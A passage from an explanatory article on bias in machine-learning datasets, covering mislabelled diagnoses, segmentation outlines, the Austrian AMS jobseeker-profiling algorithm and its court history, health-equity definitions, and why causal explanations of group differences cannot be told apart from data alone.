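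The team then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis to test. When each model could select 10 percent of these people, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer cases than models of the same type trained on the blood tests.

For diabetes, training on diagnoses instead of blood tests reduced detection only among non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32 percent of their unrecorded cases, and the model trained on blood tests found 89 percent, with no change for White participants. But the second model was not very selective, since it picked out 74 percent of all non-white participants without a diagnosis. About 3 percent of those it selected had a result in the diabetic range, hardly more than the 2.6 percent among all undiagnosed non-white participants.

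The blood test may have a measurement bias of its own. It measures HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar, and some studies suggest that South Asian and Black people have higher HbA1c than White people at the same actual blood sugar. If so, some of the extra cases are false positives.

Anaemia showed the opposite pattern. Among participants with results in the anaemia range, 57 percent of those who were non-white already had a record of anaemia, compared with 36 percent of those who were White. Records were also more complete for people from the most deprived areas. It therefore isn't safe to assume that records always miss more illness in the disadvantaged group. A missing diagnosis also isn't always a mistake, since a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline result doesn't need one.

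The anaemia models also show the testing problem from the hospital example in real data. Jeong and colleagues trained models on four different labels. The model trained on later diagnoses performed best when they tested it against later diagnoses and worst when they tested it against the blood results.

### When a model can tell the groups apart

How much wrong labels harm a group depends partly on whether the model can recognise the group's members. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports an experiment on this, which Jones and Glocker (2025) summarise in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. The researchers took medical images with disease labels and changed 25 percent of one group's positive labels to negative, to imitate underdiagnosis. They did this for eleven combinations of a dataset and a characteristic, such as chest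 X-rays and sex. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on unaltered labels.

They also measured subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell from an image which group the patient belongs to. The score is the chance that a model trained for this task, given images of one random patient from each group, correctly tells which is which, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex was hard to recognise from photographs of the retina (0.64) and very easy from chest X-rays (0.98 or more). Age and race also scored above 0.9 on chest X-rays, while every attribute tested in the eye and skin datasets scored below 0.9.

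In the eye and skin datasets, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. In the two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as separability rose. The other group was mostly unaffected, except when MIMIC was divided by sex. There, accuracy also fell significantly for men, whose labels were unaltered. Jones and Glocker think that the model had learned separate rules for women and men, and so had fewer examples for each.

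The mechanism follows from a standard identity. For an image $x$, a label $y$ and groups $a$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x).$$

Suppose an image indicates disease with a probability of 60 percent, and the model reports disease above 50 percent. In the mislabelled group, a quarter of the positive labels are missing, so only 45 percent of such images are labelled positive. A model that can recognise the group learns 45 percent and misses the disease. If it can't recognise the group, and the two groups are the same size, it learns the average of 60 and 45, or 52.5 percent, and still reports the disease, because the other group's correct labels raise the estimate. The hospital's model has access to everyone's group, so the correct labels don't help B in this way.

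That protection works only if the errors are few enough. If most of the positive labels in one group were missing, a model that blended the groups could miss disease in both.

### Biased outlines and biased tests

Some labelling errors are a matter of degree. In image segmentation, the label is an outline, for example of a tumour, and it can be too tight or too loose. Software now draws many of these outlines to save experts' time, and Ceccon and colleagues warn that partly automated labels are especially likely to reinforce biases.

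In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used 1,506 breast MRI cases that had both experts' outlines and automated ones. The automated outlines were worse for younger women. The team trained a model on the experts' outlines, with equal numbers from three age groups, and scored how well its outlines overlapped with the labels, from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 when the model was tested against the experts' outlines, but 0.056, or 40 percent larger, when the same model was tested against the automated ones. The team calls this the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the automated outlines widened the gap to 0.066, even when tested against the experts' outlines.

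Label bias doesn't explain the whole disparity, because a gap remained when both training and testing used the experts' outlines. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases didn't remove the gap either. Tumours in the youngest group were 66 percent larger on average than those in the oldest and varied more. The team concludes that the younger group's tumours are harder to learn.

Measuring with biased labels can also make a gap between groups look smaller. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took a collection of 30,000 face images and shrank the outlines for a growing share of the women. When that share went from 50 to 75 percent, a developer with only the altered labels would have seen the gap between men and women fall from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured with the original labels rose from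 5.5 to 17.0.

The same team tried to find such errors without correct labels. Their method trains models on part of the data, applies them to the rest, and flags the pixels where a model's confident prediction differs from the label. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the flagged error rate was 15 percent for women and about 3 percent for men. Once the bias is known, the team can train a model to learn each group's style of outline separately and then outline everyone in the more accurate style. This cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5, while standard fairness constraints left it almost unchanged. But the correction requires knowing which group has the better labels. Differences between prediction and label can also mean that the images are difficult. In a collection of skin photographs, the method flagged about twice as much error for darker skin as for lighter skin before the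 team had altered anything.

The audit also became weaker when the team shrank every woman's outline. The models then had no correct outlines of women to learn from, so they learned the error, and their predictions differed less from the faulty outlines. The hospital faces a similar difficulty, since nothing in its files distinguishes the 110 undiagnosed ill members of B from the healthy ones. It would have to test undiagnosed people. If it tested 100 of them chosen at random from each group, it should expect to find about one ill person in A and twelve in B.

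## Reflected inequality: accurate data about an unequal world

If the hospital tests everybody, it has the complete and correct record that the example began with. A model trained on that record predicts 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The gap between the groups was 30 percentage points among the people who visited the clinic, and zero in the files with missed diagnoses. The true gap is 10 points, and damp housing causes all of it, so better record-keeping can't reduce it any further.

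This is reflected inequality, a group difference that exists in the world and that the data record correctly. In the notation used so far, a dataset has reflected inequality and neither of the other two biases when

$$P(y\mid g=A)\neq P(y\mid g=B),\qquad P(x,y,g\mid S=1)=P(x,y,g),\qquad \tilde y=y.$$

The inequality describes the town, and the two equations rule out sampling bias and label errors. Many real datasets contain more than one kind of bias. For example, 10 points of the clinic's 30-point gap exist in the town, and the other 20 came from who turned up at the clinic.

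### What "societal bias" adds

Mitchell and colleagues divide "biased data" into statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it is, including unrepresentative samples and measurement errors. Societal bias can remain even when the data are representative and accurate, because the data may record objectionable social structures. A policy that built in those structures would work against the decision-maker's goals.

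The mention of goals is awkward because a landlord who has no objection to segregated housing has no goal that accurate data about segregation would frustrate. Few people would call his data free of societal bias for that reason. The term "reflected inequality" implies neither a goal nor an objection. It covers the higher rate of heart disease among old people as well as B's higher rate of illness, so finding it in a dataset does not by itself show that anything is wrong.

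Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, sorts cases by whether the data deviate from reality and, if they do, whether structural inequality caused the deviation. Socio-technical bias is a deviation caused by structural inequality. Lopez's example is hospital software that used spending to stand for medical need. Purely technical bias is a deviation with some other cause, such as readings that are too high because the thermometer hangs beside a heater. Societal bias involves no deviation, because the data depict the inequality correctly.

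The two schemes classify the hospital's perfect files the same way but divide the faulty ones differently. The table assumes that B is an ethnic minority and that discrimination also explains its poor access to doctors.

| The hospital's files | Rates for A and B | Mitchell and colleagues | Lopez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who visited the clinic | 10% and 40% | Statistical bias (sampling) | Socio-technical bias |
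| Everybody, with missed diagnoses | 9% and 9% | Statistical bias (measurement) | Socio-technical bias |
| Everybody, correctly diagnosed | 10% and 20% | Societal bias | Societal bias |

Mitchell and colleagues' division is more useful for repairing the files, since missing people and missing diagnoses need different repairs. Lopez's highlights that the same unequal access produced both errors and will probably produce others.

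Lopez takes the meaning of "structural inequality" from anti-discrimination law to avoid relying on an undefined idea of fairness. This makes the typology easier to apply, but what counts as structural inequality then depends on the jurisdiction. Austrian law prohibits discrimination at work by gender but not by level of education, so only a difference by gender counts as undesirable. Lopez acknowledges that poverty isn't a protected characteristic in the European directives or the main US statutes. If B were simply the town's poor, the same accurate 20 percent would fall outside the definition.

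### The Austrian employment algorithm

Lopez developed the typology to deal with a real case. In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began work on a program to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), the program was meant to make counselling more efficient and labour-market programmes more effective. The AMS piloted it from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from 1 January 2021.

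A judgment by the country's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists ten inputs: age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered with the service. The inputs did not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

Lopez's account draws on the method that Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) published in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. The developers used the service's records from 2015 onwards to look at two outcomes. The short-term one was at least three months of employment within seven months, and the long-term one was at least six months within two years. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, they built separate versions for people with incomplete records, such as immigrants, and for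 people with fragmented careers, such as young adults.

The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{job})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}.$$

Each $x$ is 1 if a description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't, and training sets the weights $w$. In an example with invented weights, a man whose sum is 0 has a 50 percent chance. If the weight for "female" is −0.2, a woman whose other entries are the same has a 45 percent chance. If she is also over fifty (−0.7) and has a health impairment (−0.6), her sum is −1.5 and her chance falls to 18 percent.

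In the real model, the weight for women was negative. The weights were also negative for disabled people, people with childcare responsibilities, citizens of countries outside the EU and people over 30, and more strongly so for people over 50. The program used the resulting chances to propose one of three groups for each person. Group A, with high chances, would get help with quick placement. Group B, with medium chances, would get the most support. The service meant to refer group C, with low chances, to outside agencies that would try to raise their chances enough to move them into B. Lopez cites an evaluation which warned that people might remain in group C.

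A negative weight could therefore help a jobseeker. A woman with otherwise good prospects might drop from A to B and become eligible for more support. The risk was to people with several deductions, such as a woman over fifty with children to look after and a non-EU passport, who could drop past B into C. Lopez connects this with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's argument that remedies aimed at people with one disadvantage tend to miss people with several. It is less clear how much people in group C stood to lose. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that they could use 90 to 95 percent of support measures but not the expensive specialised training.

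Lopez nevertheless calls the negative weight for women a correct, if simplified, depiction of the Austrian labour market. A woman was statistically less likely to find work than a man with otherwise identical entries. Deleting gender would have made the predictions less accurate without changing what happened to women who applied for jobs. Lopez instead wanted the service to change how it used the predictions, by helping group C first.

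The weight is good evidence that women did worse than men with the same entries, but weaker evidence for Lopez's explanation that the weight sums up the biases of recruiters and employers. The entries were coarse; education, as PPC Land notes, had only three levels, so some women and men with identical entries must have had quite different qualifications. Employer discrimination could account for all or only part of the remaining gap, and a regression on these ten inputs can't separate it from everything the service left out.

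The depiction also went out of date when the COVID-19 pandemic upset tourism, retail and construction. Lopez classifies the use of earlier records to predict jobs in that changed market as purely technical bias. The database also allowed only two genders, although Austrian law recognises more, and Lopez gives this as an example of socio-technical bias. The system therefore had all three of Lopez's kinds of bias, and correcting these two would have left the weight for women in place.

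### What the courts decided

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the program from the start of 2021 unless the service found a proper legal basis for it. It also argued that advisers might simply adopt the computer's result, which would amount to an automated decision of the kind European data protection law restricts. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, and the authority appealed.

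The appeal depended on a ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. On 7 December 2023 the European Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this to the employment service. The score could count as an automated decision even if an adviser formally made the final one. The judges annulled the lower court's ruling and sent the case back for it to establish how far the score determined a jobseeker's group.

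On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the employment service. Advisers always interviewed the jobseeker first and could correct the program's result, and the program couldn't overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal, and says the ruling supports the program's continued use.

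VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports, however, that by then the ban had forced the service to delete the whole project, in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, said it wouldn't revive the program because too much time had passed and one would probably use AI today instead of regression. The litigation concerned the legal basis for processing personal data and the role of the advisers, and it didn't settle whether a public service may count being a woman against someone when the statistics are accurate.

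### Where unequal base rates come from

B's members might have had the same 20 percent rate for other reasons. They might be older than A's members, play a sport that they know can cause the disease, or lack a vaccine that A's doctors offer routinely. The hospital's files would contain the same 300 ill people and the model would learn the same two figures each time, but most people would feel differently about the three cases.

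Margaret Whitehead, a British researcher, wrote *The Concepts and Principles of Equity and Health* for the World Health Organization's European office in 1990. It separates health differences in general from health inequities, which are differences that are unnecessary, avoidable, and also considered unfair. Whitehead doesn't normally count differences as inequities if they result from biological variation, such as the effect of age, or from freely chosen risks, such as skiing. She also accepts a temporary lead for a group that takes up a healthy habit first, provided the others can soon catch up. She does normally count differences caused by unhealthy living and working conditions, poor access to essential services, or harmful habits among people with little real choice.

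B's damp housing is a clear case of unhealthy living conditions, and past discrimination makes the injustice easier to see. But Whitehead's test doesn't require discrimination. If a flood had made the houses damp and the town could afford to dry them but never did, the difference would still be avoidable, and many would call it unfair.

Illness can also make people poor, as Whitehead discusses, and this makes illness more common among the poor even where poverty didn't cause it. The resulting poverty is usually avoidable, even if the original illness wasn't.

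The US Institute of Medicine used a different criterion in *Unequal Treatment* (2003), its report on race and medical care. It defined disparities as racial or ethnic differences in the quality of health care that do not result from access-related factors, clinical need, patients' preferences or the appropriateness of a treatment. "Disparity" here means only the part of a difference between groups that these factors do not explain. The definition also applies to health care, whereas Whitehead writes about health.

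Suppose the hospital treats 80 percent of the ill people in A and 60 percent of those in B. Of the 20-point gap, 5 points arise because more patients in B decline treatment, 8 because more of them lack insurance or transport, and 7 because doctors refer them less often. All 20 points are a difference, but only the 7 points from referrals are a disparity by the Institute's definition, which excludes gaps due to patients' preferences or access to care. By Whitehead's criteria, the 8 points from lack of insurance or transport would normally be inequitable too. Even the 5 points from declined treatment may be unfair, if patients decline because doctors treated their parents badly.

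The choice of definition depends partly on who is being held to account. The Institute was examining what happens to patients who reach the health system, so it could reasonably set aside obstacles that keep people from reaching it. A health minister who is responsible for insurance can't justify excluding those obstacles on the same grounds.

Some algorithmic fairness researchers subtract in much the same way. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a ranking of job candidates may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with job-relevant education. The proposed audit removes whatever the relevant features explain and tests whether group membership still makes a difference. This can detect an employer ranking equally qualified women lower, but it doesn't measure whether women had an equal chance to obtain the qualifications,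 so it would count an injustice at school as a legitimate explanation.

Preferences raise a similar difficulty. Some of the Austrian women who took longer to find work may have looked only for part-time jobs near home. The database would have the same entry for a woman who preferred to spend afternoons with her children and one who had no nursery within reach.

When several causes act together, it may be impossible to say how much of a gap each is responsible for. In a version of the hospital example where B's members are also older than A's, age alone might raise B's rate from 10 to 13 percent, and so might damp alone, while the two together raise it to 20 because damp does more harm to the old. Repairing the houses would then remove 7 of the 10 points, and so would making B's members as young as A's. These reductions add up to 14 points, so they can't both be shares of a 10-point gap. The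 town can still calculate how much repairs would lower B's rate, which is more useful than housing's share of the gap for deciding whether to make them.

### Is there a neutral truth to reflect?

All of this assumes that data can depict the world correctly, but critics may doubt that there is a neutral world to depict. Crime is the usual example. Mitchell and colleagues argue that perfectly measured crime would be free of statistical bias but not of normative bias, because crime rates depend partly on how a society defines crime. Lopez remarks repeatedly that "reality" is a contested term and that choosing a version of it is a normative act. Even the two-gender database can change category, because it deviates from reality when compared with the genders people have, but correctly depicts a society that sorts people into two.

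Suppose 200 of the 1,000 residents in each of two neighbourhoods drink outdoors on summer evenings. In one neighbourhood, the drinkers all use their own gardens, and in the other they use the park. The town then bans drinking in parks. A perfect record of offences will show a rate of zero in the first neighbourhood and 20 percent in the second, although the residents behave alike. No police officer has made a mistake, and more data would not change the figures.

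The Austrian outcome also depended on a definition. The developers counted months of employment, so months a parent spent caring for a child were treated the same as months spent looking for work without success. An employment service has good reason to count this way, but a model trained on this outcome can't be a neutral measure of how much people work.

The objection shows that "accurate" is incomplete until someone names the quantity being measured. The park records are accurate about offences but would be badly misleading about drinking. However, the objection doesn't show that there are no facts once the quantity is named. If the police record only half of the people who drink in the park, the offence rate in the files is wrong by the town's own definition. Critics of policing also need such facts, because the complaint that police arrest Black people more often than White people for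 the same conduct compares arrests with conduct. It couldn't be true if there were no facts about who did what.

Categories also differ in how much they depend on a society's choices. A death is much the same event under any government, while vagrancy is an offence only where a law makes it one. Many diagnoses fall in between because doctors have to agree on a threshold. The objection is therefore strong for crime and creditworthiness but rather weak for the hospital's disease.

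Lopez supports the point about crime with the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used questionnaire for assessing offenders. It covers unemployment, financial problems and past school suspensions, which Lopez takes as a sign that the definition of crime overlaps heavily with racialised poverty. These questions are weaker evidence than the park example because they are predictors, not part of the definition. Unemployment could predict convictions because laws target what poor people do, but also because poverty drives some people to steal or because the police patrol poor areas more.

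Sometimes people deliberately discard accurate information. Mitchell and colleagues mention that US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that one pretrial tool stopped counting missed court dates after a certain time. Both rules are meant to let people leave their past behind, so they rest on a view about how to judge a person rather than about what happened.

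### Does the inequality carry through to the model?

Zhao (2026), in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, challenges the common assumption that models are biased because they preserve society's biases from their training data. Philosophers of data largely reject the idea that data have essential features that every analysis preserves. Zhao sees a tension between that view and the claim that social biases pass easily into models despite all attempts to remove them, since the claim treats bias as just such a feature.

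The hospital's model shows why a disparity in the data doesn't always carry over to the predictions. If the files contained no feature except the group and the hospital deleted it, the model would predict 15 percent for everybody, and the disparity in its predictions would vanish even though the data came from the same unequal town. Suppose instead that the files also contain a postcode. In the north live 900 members of A and 100 of B, in the south live 100 members of A and 900 of B, and within each group illness is equally common in both places. The north then has 110 ill people among 1,000 and the south has 190, so a model that uses only the postcode predicts 11 percent for the north and 19 percent for the south. The average prediction is 11.8 percent for A and 18.2 percent for B, which preserves 6.4 points of the original 10-point gap.

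The same arithmetic suggests an answer to Zhao's puzzle. Bias persists because training keeps any pattern that reduces the error, and a group difference reduces the error whenever some feature helps predict group membership. Attempts to remove the difference tend to fail because engineers still reward the model for accuracy on data that contains it.

That answer works for tables of people and outcomes, but it is less complete for language models, whose training texts contain stereotypes that may not match any real difference. Zhao's criticism also still applies to anyone who concludes that a model is biased from an unequal dataset alone. How much of the inequality reaches the predictions depends on the features, the label and the training method. In the postcode example, none of it would have reached them if both groups had been spread evenly across the town.

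## Why a dataset cannot show which kind of bias it contains

The hospital has to test people because studying the files more closely won't reveal how many are ill. The recorded rate is 9 percent in both groups. In the town the files came from, 100 members of A and 200 of B are ill, but the files would look the same if only 90 members of each group were ill and doctors had diagnosed them all. If healthy people are never diagnosed, any base rate for B from 9 to 100 percent fits the files, as long as doctors diagnose a smaller share of B's ill members when the base rate is higher.

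Sampling bias, measurement bias and reflected inequality can also leave identical data. Suppose the hospital has files on 500 people from group A and 500 from group B, and 50 people in A and 100 in B have a diagnosis. Any of these towns, with 1,000 people in each group, could have produced those files, ignoring chance differences in who was selected.

| What the town has | Ill in A | Ill in B | Who is in the files | Who gets a diagnosis |
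|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected inequality | 100 | 200 | A random half of each group | Every ill person |
| Sampling bias | 100 | 100 | A random half of A; in B, all 100 ill people and 400 of the 900 healthy ones | Every ill person |
| Measurement bias | 200 | 200 | A random half of each group | Every ill person in B, half of those in A |

A model trained on the files would give B double A's risk in all three towns, but B's actual risk is double A's only in the town with reflected inequality. Explanations like these are observationally equivalent, meaning that they propose different causes but predict the same data. Collecting more files in the same way wouldn't show which one is correct.

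### Drawing the causes

Researchers compare such explanations by drawing causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. One thing causes another if changing it from outside would change how likely the other is. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, a paper on bias in medical imaging, give an example with four variables:

$$\text{deafness}\leftarrow\text{age}\rightarrow\text{bladder cancer}\leftarrow\text{cigarettes}$$

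Deafness and bladder cancer are correlated in this population because age causes both, although neither affects the other. Among people of the same age, the correlation disappears. Age and smoking, by contrast, are unrelated in the whole population but correlated among cancer patients. If a patient is too young for age to be a likely cause, the patient is more likely to have smoked. Selecting people by something that two variables both influence creates a correlation between them. The local clinic's files have this problem, because a person's group and health both affect whether they visit.

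Different causal diagrams can imply the same correlations. For example, the chains "housing → damp → illness" and "illness → damp → housing" allow exactly the same ones. People reject the second chain because they know from outside the dataset that illness doesn't make walls damp.

Questions about individuals are even harder to answer. A dataset can record whether a bank lent to a particular woman, but not whether it would have lent to her if she had been a man. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, cite a theorem that observational data alone are almost never enough to answer such counterfactual questions.

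### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones and colleagues divide the information in a medical image into features that the disease produces, $x_Z$, and features that reveal the patient's group, $x_A$, such as skin colour or the traces of a particular scanner. In the version that Jones and Glocker give, a dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label $y$ once the disease features are known:

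$$p(y\mid x_Z)=p(y\mid x_Z,x_A).$$

By this definition, even the hospital's complete and correct files are biased. Suppose the disease leaves a shadow on a scan in 80 percent of ill people, and 10 percent of healthy people have a similar shadow. Then 170 people in A have a shadow, and 80 of them (47 percent) are ill. In B, 240 people have one, and 160 of them (67 percent) are ill. The same shadow is stronger evidence of illness in a member of B, so a model predicts more accurately if it works out the patient's group. "Unbiased" is a technical term here, and Jones and colleagues judge separately whether each cause is fair.

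A disease can differ between groups in how common it is, how it looks in the image, or how people label it. Jones and colleagues call these disparities in prevalence, presentation and annotation. Prevalence disparities include both reflected inequality and the clinic's kind of sampling bias, because who enters the data can also create a link between group and disease. Annotation disparities are measurement bias in the label. Presentation disparities add a fourth kind of bias to the three discussed so far. For example, *CIPHER* (2026) notes that a collapsed lung can look different in a smaller chest. It draws four causal pathways for chest X-rays instead of three, and it uses "prevalence bias" for a pathway that runs through the selection of patients, so the names of the mechanisms also vary between papers.

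Presentation and annotation are easy to confuse. Suppose the files with missed diagnoses also include a scan of everybody, and doctors diagnosed ill people at the same rate whether or not they had a shadow. Both groups then have 72 people with a shadow and a diagnosis, but B has 168 with a shadow and no diagnosis, compared with 98 in A. A researcher might conclude that doctors had missed many cases in B, and would be right. But the files would be identical if doctors had missed nobody and the 168 people had harmless scars from old infections. The researcher can use the scans to tell these two situations apart only by assuming that a shadow means the same thing in both groups.

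Jones and colleagues give six medical examples, one fair and one unfair for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Cause they call fair | Cause they call unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, which a model predicts from brain scans | Race affects who can get to a skin clinic, which distorts the disease rates among its patients |
| Presentation | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
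| Annotation | Doctors consider age when deciding whether a CT scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease | Software takes labels from radiologists' reports and reads one language better than another |

They write that the causal structures in each pair are "indistinguishable from observational data alone". The brain scans and the photographs of skin share a statistical pattern, in which features that reveal the group help to predict the label.

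However, the pairs combine two different difficulties. A survey of who visits skin clinics could reveal the unequal access behind the skin data. With osteoporosis, researchers might know exactly how doctors use a patient's age and still disagree about whether doctors should use it.

### Identical numbers from different equations

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, prove that two quite different situations can produce identical data. In a version of their example about loans, the group $a$ is 1 or −1, and a financial record $x_2$ reflects whether the person repays. Group membership is also correlated with repayment. The logarithm of the odds of repayment is then

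$$2a+2x_2=2(a+x_2),$$

so the best score is $a+x_2$, which gives people extra points for belonging to one group. In the other situation, groups differ in wealth, $x_3$, and repayment depends on nothing else. The logarithm of the odds is $2x_3$, and the best score is simply wealth. If wealth has the same distribution in each group as $a+x_2$ has in the first situation, then group, repayment and best score have the same joint distribution in both.

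Any test that uses only these quantities must therefore give the same result for both scores. Hardt and colleagues think the score with extra points looks like profiling, while the one based on wealth doesn't seem directly discriminatory. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) objects that they offer only intuition for treating the two differently. It points out that causal definitions of discrimination can distinguish the two scores, but anyone who applies such a definition has to supply the causal diagram.

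Data can still rule out some explanations. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) re-examines a well-known case in which a university admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, a gap that largely disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department. It shows that several causal definitions of fairness are compatible with exactly the same observed distributions. If a statistical test finds a dependence that is incompatible with all of them, the admissions were unfair by every one of these definitions. Otherwise the result is "undecidable", because an unfair process could have produced the same figures. Both conclusions depend on which causal models the analysis allows.

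Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, presents a program, written with four colleagues at an Italian bank, that generates artificial data with chosen biases. Its users can set both the world and the errors in recording it. In their lending example, a score $S$ stands for a person's true ability to repay, and $A$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Leaving out the details of income and neighbourhood, the program calculates

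$$S=\text{resources}-\beta_h A+\text{noise},\qquad \tilde S=S-\beta_m A+\text{noise}.$$

It then labels people above the average score as repaying. The number $\beta_h$ sets historical bias, a real disadvantage that women have in repaying. The number $\beta_m$ sets measurement bias, which Baumann and colleagues illustrate with bank clerks who are more lenient about men's deadlines. Substituting one equation into the other gives

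$$\tilde S=\text{resources}-(\beta_h+\beta_m)A+\text{noise}.$$

The recorded labels depend only on the sum of the two biases. If women's recorded scores are 2 points lower than those of men with the same resources, real disadvantage could account for both points, clerks' leniency toward men could account for both, or each could account for one. Measurement also adds noise, but this doesn't help separate the two biases, because greater ordinary variation between people would look the same. The distinction matters in practice because the same fairness corrections work differently on the two biases in Baumann and colleagues' experiments.

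The two kinds of bias are easier to tell apart when they affect a feature instead of the label. Suppose one group has lower admissions test scores. If the test understates its members' skills, they will do better at university than other students with the same scores, and if the test is accurate they won't. Reliable records of their later success could therefore show which explanation is right. The dataset provides no such check on a biased label, because the label is itself the record of success.

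Baumann and colleagues define historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that "in principle" should not exist. They acknowledge that this definition relies on a belief about how the groups should compare, which no setting in the program can provide.

### Two starting assumptions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, try to make such beliefs explicit. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, which contains measurable proxies for them. A college that wants applicants with grit but has only their questionnaire answers has to assume something about how those answers relate to grit.

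Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, or worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements preserve the real similarities and differences between people, apart from a small error. Under "we're all equal", all groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, state exact versions. If $Y'$ is the true quality, $Y$ the record and $Z$ the group, the worldviews are

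$$Y'=Y\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y'\perp Z,$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of".

The hospital's files with missed diagnoses are consistent with both worldviews. Someone who trusts the files concludes that 9 percent of each group is ill, and someone who assumes the groups are equal finds nothing in the files to contradict that, but both are wrong about the town. Yeom and Tschantz think that neither worldview is likely to hold exactly, and they propose intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the record is against a group. These are more realistic, but a user still has to get the parameter from outside the record.

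It is fair to call these assumptions untestable when they concern innate potential, but too strong when they concern a disease. The hospital can check them with a better test for the disease, although it can't check them against its own files.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. They count both readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. However, testing the whole town would refute the claim that A and B are equally ill, but not a claim about how to treat them.

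The second reading also depends on when one makes the comparison. Friedler and colleagues cite John Roemer's idea that people disagree about the age up to which society should level the playing field. Baumann describes a later refinement by Hertweck and colleagues, who add a space for people's potential. Members of B may have had the same potential for health at birth as members of A and lost some of it to damp housing. Accurate files would then show a real difference that someone who believes in equal potential would attribute to unfair treatment.

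### An empirical gap and a moral gap

A dataset alone doesn't show whether it is unfairly biased. To judge that, we also need to know which causes produced the data, which is an empirical question, and which of those causes are unfair, which is a moral question that people may be unsure or disagree about.

Outside evidence can narrow the empirical gap. Besides testing undiagnosed people, the hospital could link its files to death certificates and see whether undiagnosed members of B later die of the disease more often than those in the other group. It could also run an audit in which actors from both groups describe the same symptoms to doctors. A natural experiment, an event that changes one cause and leaves the others alone, might help too. If a clinic opened in B's part of town and B's recorded rate doubled within weeks, missed diagnoses would be a more plausible explanation than a sudden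 rise in the illness.

In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that models reading chest X-rays wrongly cleared patients from historically underserved groups more often than others, and concluded that the models underdiagnosed these patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) answered in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences in age and disease rates could produce a similar pattern. In one of the datasets, 21 percent of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 9 percent of those over 40, so a single cut-off for all patients would probably give unequal error rates even if every label were correct. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critical letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and the original team replied to Bernhardt and colleagues.

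Bernhardt and colleagues also raised what Parikh's team later called the "biased ruler" problem. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so any underdiagnosis would affect the test labels too and could make a fair model look unfair. In the hospital example, a model that correctly flagged all 200 ill members of B would seem to raise false alarms for 110 of the 910 members without a diagnosis (12 percent), compared with 10 of 910 in A (1 percent). Parikh and colleagues found a similar distortion when they deliberately enlarged outlines in one of their tests. The measured gap between groups was 8.28 points, while the true gap was 1.65.

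Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the experiment couldn't show whether the X-ray models were fair. They also argue that if doctors did underdiagnose some groups, relabelling the images is the most effective remedy.

Some methods look for wrong labels within a dataset. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes and flags the most influential examples as possibly mislabeled. Its experiments used handwritten digits and chest X-rays with deliberately flipped labels. A flipped label can stand out when similar images have a different label. This reasoning assumes that similar images should have the same label in every group, which may not hold if a disease looks different across groups.

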